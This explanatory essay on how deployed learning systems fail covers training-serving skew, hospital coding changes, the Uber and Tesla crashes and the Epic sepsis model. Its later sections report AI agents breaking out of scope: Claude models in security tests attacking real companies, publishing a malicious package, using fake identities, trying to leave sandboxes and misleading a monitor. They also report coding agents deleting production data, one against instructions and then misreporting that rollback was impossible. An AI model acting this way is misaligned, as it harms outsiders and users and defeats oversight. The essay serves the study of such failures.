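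A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program appear frozen. They also deleted old reasoning from idle sessions to make them faster to resume, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Finally, they told the model to write at most 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem with this instruction, but after users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions.

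### Training and serving data in Google's app store

The data a model receives can also differ from its training data as soon as it starts serving (answering real requests). The resulting gap in performance is called training-serving skew. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, lists three causes: different code may prepare the data for training and for serving, the data may change in between, or the model's output may influence the data it later receives.

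*TFX*, a 2017 paper on Google's machine-learning platform, describes such a case in the model that ranks apps in the Google Play store. Engineers compared the training data with the logs of live requests from the same day and found that a few features always present in the training data were always missing from the logs. Removing this difference raised the rate of app installations from the store's main page by 2% in a controlled experiment.

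A missing feature can change a ranking without producing an odd-looking score. Suppose a model adds half the value of a feature to each app's base score. App A has a base of 1 and a feature value of 3, so it scores 2.5. App B has a base of 2 and a feature value of 0, so it scores 2. If the feature is missing and the software substitutes 0, A's score drops to 1, below B's. A test on held-out data would not reveal this, just as it could not reveal that the fever model depends on Celsius.

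Zinkevich describes another fault in the Play store, where a table that supplied data to a model had not been updated for six months. Refreshing it also raised installations by 2%. Such a fault can last a long time because a regularly retrained model adjusts to the stale data and gets worse only gradually. Both 2% figures come from Google's accounts of its own products, which don't include the number of installations.

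Sometimes engineers reuse upstream software unchanged for a new purpose. Google+, Google's former social network, had a page of popular new posts, and the software that prepared data for it discarded older posts. Engineers copied this software for the network's main stream, where older posts still mattered, but the copy still discarded them. To prevent differences between training and serving, Zinkevich recommends saving the features the model receives in live use and training later versions on them. YouTube's home page improved significantly after its engineers did this.

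### When a hospital changes its records

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive-care record system from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system used different codes for measurements, so heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained to use item 211 would receive no heart rate for any later patient, even though nurses were still measuring it.

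Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect using data from 21,877 intensive-care stays. Their models used a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who survived:

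AUROC = P(score of a patient who died > score of a patient who survived)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the raw item codes, the AUROC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell by 0.29, more than half the distance between a perfect ranking and guessing. Using expert knowledge to group the 181 measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate codes supplied the same input, reduced the drop to 0.06. For predicting a stay of more than three days, the drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped ones.

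Most of the models did not recover quickly, even when the researchers retrained them every year on all earlier records. One type, which had a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. Earlier studies had missed the problem because the public version of the dataset disguises dates. Researchers in those studies had mixed old and new records at random, so their models could learn both sets of codes before the test.

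This experiment used stored records and harmed no patients. A hospital running such a model would probably notice if nearly all its measurements went blank overnight. Smaller changes are harder to notice, and hospitals have made many such changes to their diagnosis codes. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes might have interrupted the supply of codes and changed how staff assign them. Staff typically assign these codes for billing after a patient leaves. An emergency patient may get a code only for the immediate complaint, while an inpatient's codes may include long-standing illnesses. Recorded diabetes could therefore rise simply because the hospital admitted more of its emergency patients.

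Diagnosis codes can also define the outcome that a model is meant to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models of suicide risk and identified suicide attempts from ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. If coding habits change, both the model's inputs and the outcome labels used to judge it may change, and a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* tried to separate these causes for a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration. The study measured changes in the outcome and in each input, then retrained the model without the suspect inputs and again measured how its performance changed over time.

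*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model running in a hospital's live record system. Its developers had carefully matched the features in their historical data to live sources by hand, but once the model was in use, the features' distributions still differed from those in the historical data.

### Reasonable changes and missing knowledge

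Most of these changes made sense to the people who made them. Cloudflare's engineers were making a database safer, and Anthropic's were replacing a workaround with a proper fix. But the TPU servers were misconfigured by mistake, and the table in the Play store went stale because its updates stopped.

Often the people making a change had no easy way to learn that a model depended on the old behaviour. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Cloudflare's query was much like an undeclared consumer of the database, because it relied on a detail of the permissions that no one had promised to preserve. Zinkevich recommends giving every feature a named owner and a description, so that a model's developers know whom to ask about it. The owner also needs a list of the models that use the feature, to warn their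 developers before a change.

Such a list would not have prevented the disappearing-token fault. Anthropic's engineers knew that Claude depended on the code they were changing, but they did not know that the workaround was hiding a second bug.

After the outage, Cloudflare said it would treat configuration files from its own systems as cautiously as files from users. A check of a file's structure could have rejected the duplicate features, and a similar check could detect that a hospital's heart-rate column had gone blank. The stale table in the Play store could have passed both checks, because its columns were still full of values that had been correct six months earlier.

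## Cases where the people or the place of use differed from the plan

A learned component can fail even when unchanged software gives it accurate input, because its designers were wrong about the people who work with it or the place where it runs. For example, the designers of a test car may count on someone in the driver's seat to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do. A hospital may install a model developed with data from other hospitals' patients.

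### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data.

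The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
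| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions.

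Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres to the left. Software can work out that the object will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the object's class changes between the two measurements, the software has only the second position and can't calculate a speed from it. The woman walked across the road for several seconds, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object that had never moved.

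Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. It could still infer a goal from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The design assumed that people would not cross in such places, but Uber knew that they did. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. By then Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The strip between the two carriageways had a brick path that looked like a walkway, though signs told pedestrians to use the crossing.

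The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. If it could not, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, not to brake hard to make the impact less severe.

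The delay probably made less difference than the late recognition. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

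The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

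With that system off, safety depended on the operator. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She had to notice the emergency herself, because the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

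Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely to go unnoticed. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

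### Tesla Autopilot and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's investigation of this supervision is separate from its investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear.

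In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

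The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Autopilot's main assumption about people was that the driver would be attentive. It had a check for this, but a driver could pass the check without watching the road. In its warnings, Tesla asked drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which is easier to measure than attention but does not guarantee it.

Some drivers may also have misunderstood what the car was doing. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

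These figures do not give a crash rate. They leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and intervened in time, and Tesla did not learn of every crash. It mostly received data when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that US police record. But NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with few restrictions on where they could use the system. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering.

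In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, and updated their software remotely. The update made the warnings larger on some models, increased monitoring just after activation and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a setting that made an accidental steering override cancel cruise control too, so that the car would slow noticeably.

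By May 2024, NHTSA had opened a query into whether this remedy was adequate. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

| Type of crash | Cases in the review up to August 2023 | Early count with the update installed |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering | 111 | 5 |

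All three types of crash still occurred after the update. The smaller numbers do not mean that it worked, because they cover a much shorter period and NHTSA did not yet have the mileage. When NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The new setting for steering overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Fortune (2024) reported that Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, said Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

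NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. That figure measures only installation, so it doesn't show whether drivers of updated cars watch the road. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars built in China to add in-car driver monitoring (Hilotin, 2026, *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*). This is closer to checking the assumption that drivers watch the road, because a camera can observe where a driver is looking.

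### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, which supplies record systems to many US hospitals, included in its software a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on records from three health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital.

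They used 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC, the measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.63. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. A nurse or doctor would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis or would develop it. The workload could be heavier, because a patient's score can cross the threshold more than once.

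Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot raise the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. To improve how the model ranks patients by risk, a hospital would have to change the model or its inputs.

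Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that it defines sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors and patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore has at least two possible causes. The model may have worked less well on Michigan's patients, or it may have predicted billing codes better than it predicted the illness. The second problem could arise even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

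Epic released a revised version in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. These changes address both possible causes, but they don't automatically solve a third problem, which is that the records reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who orders a blood culture or antibiotics probably suspects an infection, and a model can give a high score based on that order. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested the Epic model again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only the scores from before clinicians began to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

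A model like this can look accurate because the staff are good at recognising sepsis. If they start waiting for its alerts before ordering tests, the model loses some of the information that made its alerts accurate. A hospital that retrains the model on its own records should therefore also check the accuracy of predictions made before the first blood culture.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

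Waymo's driverless taxis can send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a junction with an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting.

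Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. They work well if signals fail one at a time, because remote staff then receive only an occasional request. A power cut breaks this assumption because many signals fail together and cars across the fleet send requests at the same time. As an invented example, suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. Each stopped car may also block others, which could then need help too.

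A test of one car at one unlit signal would probably not have revealed the problem. The car would have stopped, asked for confirmation, received it within seconds and driven on. To reveal it, the test would have to include as many cars as might ask for help at once and only as many people as would be available to answer.

Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively, and improve its emergency procedures. Fewer confirmations reduce delays, but people then check fewer of the cars' decisions. The effect of such a change has to be measured on the road. Waymo issued a recall in 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, but NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the fix, and it has opened a query into that remedy.

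### Whether "operator error" explains these failures

The phrase "operator error" fits the Tempe crash better than the others. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors. The operator had accepted a defined duty and completed about three weeks of training. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that she knew phone use was forbidden while the car was moving. Watching a television show is also different from losing attention through tiredness. Many ordinary safety arrangements depend on trained employees following clear rules.

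The opposing argument is that Uber's design relied on a level of attention that people do not sustain. The NTSB cites research on air traffic controllers, industrial monitoring and other settings, and concludes that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. They get worse at it when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less attentive. People who approve an AI agent's actions have a similar task. The operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. Landsberg, who criticised her use of the phone, also called the crash predictable and attributed her behaviour to such complacency.

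Both arguments can be right, because an operator can be at fault for breaking a rule that the designers should have expected some operators to break. In Jackson's relation, "the operator is watching the road" was a domain assumption, and the safety requirement failed when it was false, whoever was to blame. Uber also had evidence against the assumption, since even its infrequent checks had found 18 operators using their phones.

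The case for operator error is weaker with Autopilot. A Tesla owner is a customer, with no supervisor and without an employee's training. NHTSA also found the same late reactions across many crashes, a pattern that replacing one careless driver would not change. The owner still has a duty to watch the road, but Tesla could observe how its customers behaved and redesign the system to suit.

The phrase hardly applies to the other two cases. Waymo's remote staff could have answered every request correctly and still fallen behind. The Michigan test measured the model's missed cases and false alarms on stored records, so nurses' and doctors' responses played no part in them. In a working hospital, staff would have a reason to take alerts less seriously if seven of every eight were false, as they were in Michigan's records. If a nurse then ignored a correct alert, an incident report might still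 call it operator error.

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed both the software and the operator's job. The software now allowed for pedestrians away from crossings, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and no longer delayed braking. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The person in the driver's seat still had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Previously, an operator could drive alone for up to ten hours. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and put a second person in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

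## Cases where an agent had a false picture of its environment

A language-model agent learns where it is running from its prompt and from the results of its own actions. If the prompt is wrong, those results may contradict it, and the agent's next step depends on how it resolves the contradiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In all four, the model had internet access even though its prompt stated that it had none.

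### Four exercises with an open connection

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a piece of secret information called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, ran the environment, and a misconfiguration that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about had left it connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. For these tests, Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

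In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the exercise harm no outsider, and the specification was an instruction to find the flag by breaking into computers. The domain assumption connecting them was that the model could reach only simulated computers. This assumption was written in the prompt, but it was false.

In at least three of the incidents, something in the exercise had gone wrong besides the open connection, which did not by itself lead a model to a stranger's computer.

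| Model | Other circumstances | How the model described the real systems | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target computer shut down after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, until late in the run | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
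| Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist on the real public registry | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

The failures initially went unnoticed. Anthropic began looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, and that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. The review missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

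### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the simulated target without success. It searched next for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the website of a real company with almost the same name. In its written reasoning, it described the site and its users as real. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

To find out why, Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the exercise network could reach the site. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

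The researchers also used resampling: editing a transcript, restarting the model from that point and counting how often it takes the same kind of action. Without edits, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing a business several years old made almost no difference (67%), because the model already treated the company as real. A banner on the site saying access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero.

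Opus 4.7 correctly understood what the system was, but it wrongly inferred from a matching name and a working connection that it had permission to attack it. It could have questioned that inference, but its reasoning raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the reruns.

### The research model and the replica of the internet

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, tested its surroundings. After its target disappeared, it wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether the internet it could reach was real. Security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies arrived implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site was missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that the computers near its old target belonged to other contestants.

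Anthropic showed each piece of this evidence separately to a fresh copy of the model, which judged that 66% of the pieces indicated the real internet. In the original run, the model had interpreted only 31% that way. The model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays.

Much later, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed away in only 5.5% of replays, so a designer could not rely on this correction. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). But its decisions may not be independent, because a model that has explained away one company's name may explain away the next in the same way. Anthropic says it could then continue indefinitely.

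An instruction that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed made much more difference. With it, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but its command for doing so did not work.

### Mythos 5 and evidence that did not change its actions

Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early on, it wrote that doing so on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then reasoned that the registry must be simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind the security certificates and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

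The model then spent most of the session trying to get an account. It looked for a phone number, and for money to pay for one, before finding another route. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then fifteen real systems had installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's system leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Mythos 5 described the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

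Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly labelled about 1% as real, called 72% part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The fresh copies also had not seen the surrounding transcript, which included the prompt's statement that there was no internet access.

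The model's behavior in the resampling tests is harder to excuse. Researchers edited the evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, making the internet look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise at about the same rate, roughly 45%. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

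Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model continues mainly because it has already started.

An agent's false picture could also spread to a monitor. Anthropic tested a system in which another Claude model reads transcripts afterwards and looks for reckless behaviour. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

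### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the ordinary code that runs a model's actions and passes back the results.) The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Designers of such exercises also add realistic details on purpose, which makes those details weaker evidence that a system is real. The newest of the three models had stopped by itself, which the company took as a hopeful sign.

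Realistic detail should change a model's view less when simulations can imitate it well. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each new detail is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent details, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the internet is real (2¹⁰ / 99). If simulations copy details so well that each is only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet, the odds after ten are still about 38 to 1 in favour of a simulation. The July argument works for a realistic login page, but much less well for phone services, payment processors and outside companies that install a package unprompted, since few designers would build all that for one exercise.

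By the end of August, Anthropic had begun to change its view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still describes a failure of operational security, but adds two preliminary findings about the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness, and concludes that the incidents were serious cases of misalignment. Anthropic also admits there that its July account relied too heavily on the models' own statements as evidence of their beliefs.

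The experiments changed the company's view and weakened its July reason for optimism, since the research model's decision to stop turned out to be rare. Researchers also examined the models with tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the output described the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

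The two accounts are compatible. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintains, but a more careful model would have stopped even without one. Anthropic wrote both accounts about its own products, so outside scrutiny matters. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

It is only partly clear why Mythos 5 was worse than the others. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, which may teach a model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. The company had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. It released a version that lacked this training and that employees found more usable, and it now calls leaving the training out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged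 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### How often the behaviour recurs

Anthropic could not estimate a rate from four incidents, so it built simulated versions of the situation. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the stated scope. In another, a model doing ordinary software or data work could not finish its task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

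| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

"Severely harmful" here includes deceiving a person, faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 stands out in the first column, and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs. In the second column, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

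These percentages don't measure how often models behave badly in everyday use. The software that ran the simulations was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in practice. It is also hard to build a simulation that a model won't recognise as one. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was fake. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that the infrastructure was real but that the people it met were bots or actors. The original incidents show that a model can't reliably tell when it is in a simulation, so one that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do real harm.

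### A British test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in July 2026, but it had left the internet connection open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions.

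Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But the institute also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the mistake explains only part of it. The testers also made an unstated assumption. They did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

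The institute's researchers then reproduced the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently called the people it was targeting simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, which suggests that the problem is not specific to Anthropic's training. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

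### A claim about the environment and an instruction

The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if one setting is wrong. It then does more harm than saying nothing, because the model can conclude from it that anything resembling the internet must be fake, and treat realistic details as signs of an elaborate fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when the connection is open. Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards to phrase boundaries as instructions like this, and to state in every prompt which systems and actions are in scope.

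The change removes the false premise, but a written boundary is still only text that the model reads. The effect of the scope reminders faded, which suggests that the effect of a written boundary may not last through a run of 10 or 30 hours either. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it can't. AISI (2026) likewise holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

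### Two coding agents that deleted production data

Programmers usually test changes in a separate copy of a system, called staging or development, before changing production, the copy that customers use. A coding agent can confuse the two, or act on production when no separate copy exists.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the finished programs. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It nevertheless ran a command that wiped a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked on seeing an empty result from the database. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's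 chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development and production databases so that an agent's experiments would no longer reach live data.

The other deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with login credentials while working in staging. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held production data and its backups. In an explanation that Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

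Crane had also made an assumption. By his account, he created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Anyone who relied on the backups was assuming they would survive the loss of the volume they were stored on.

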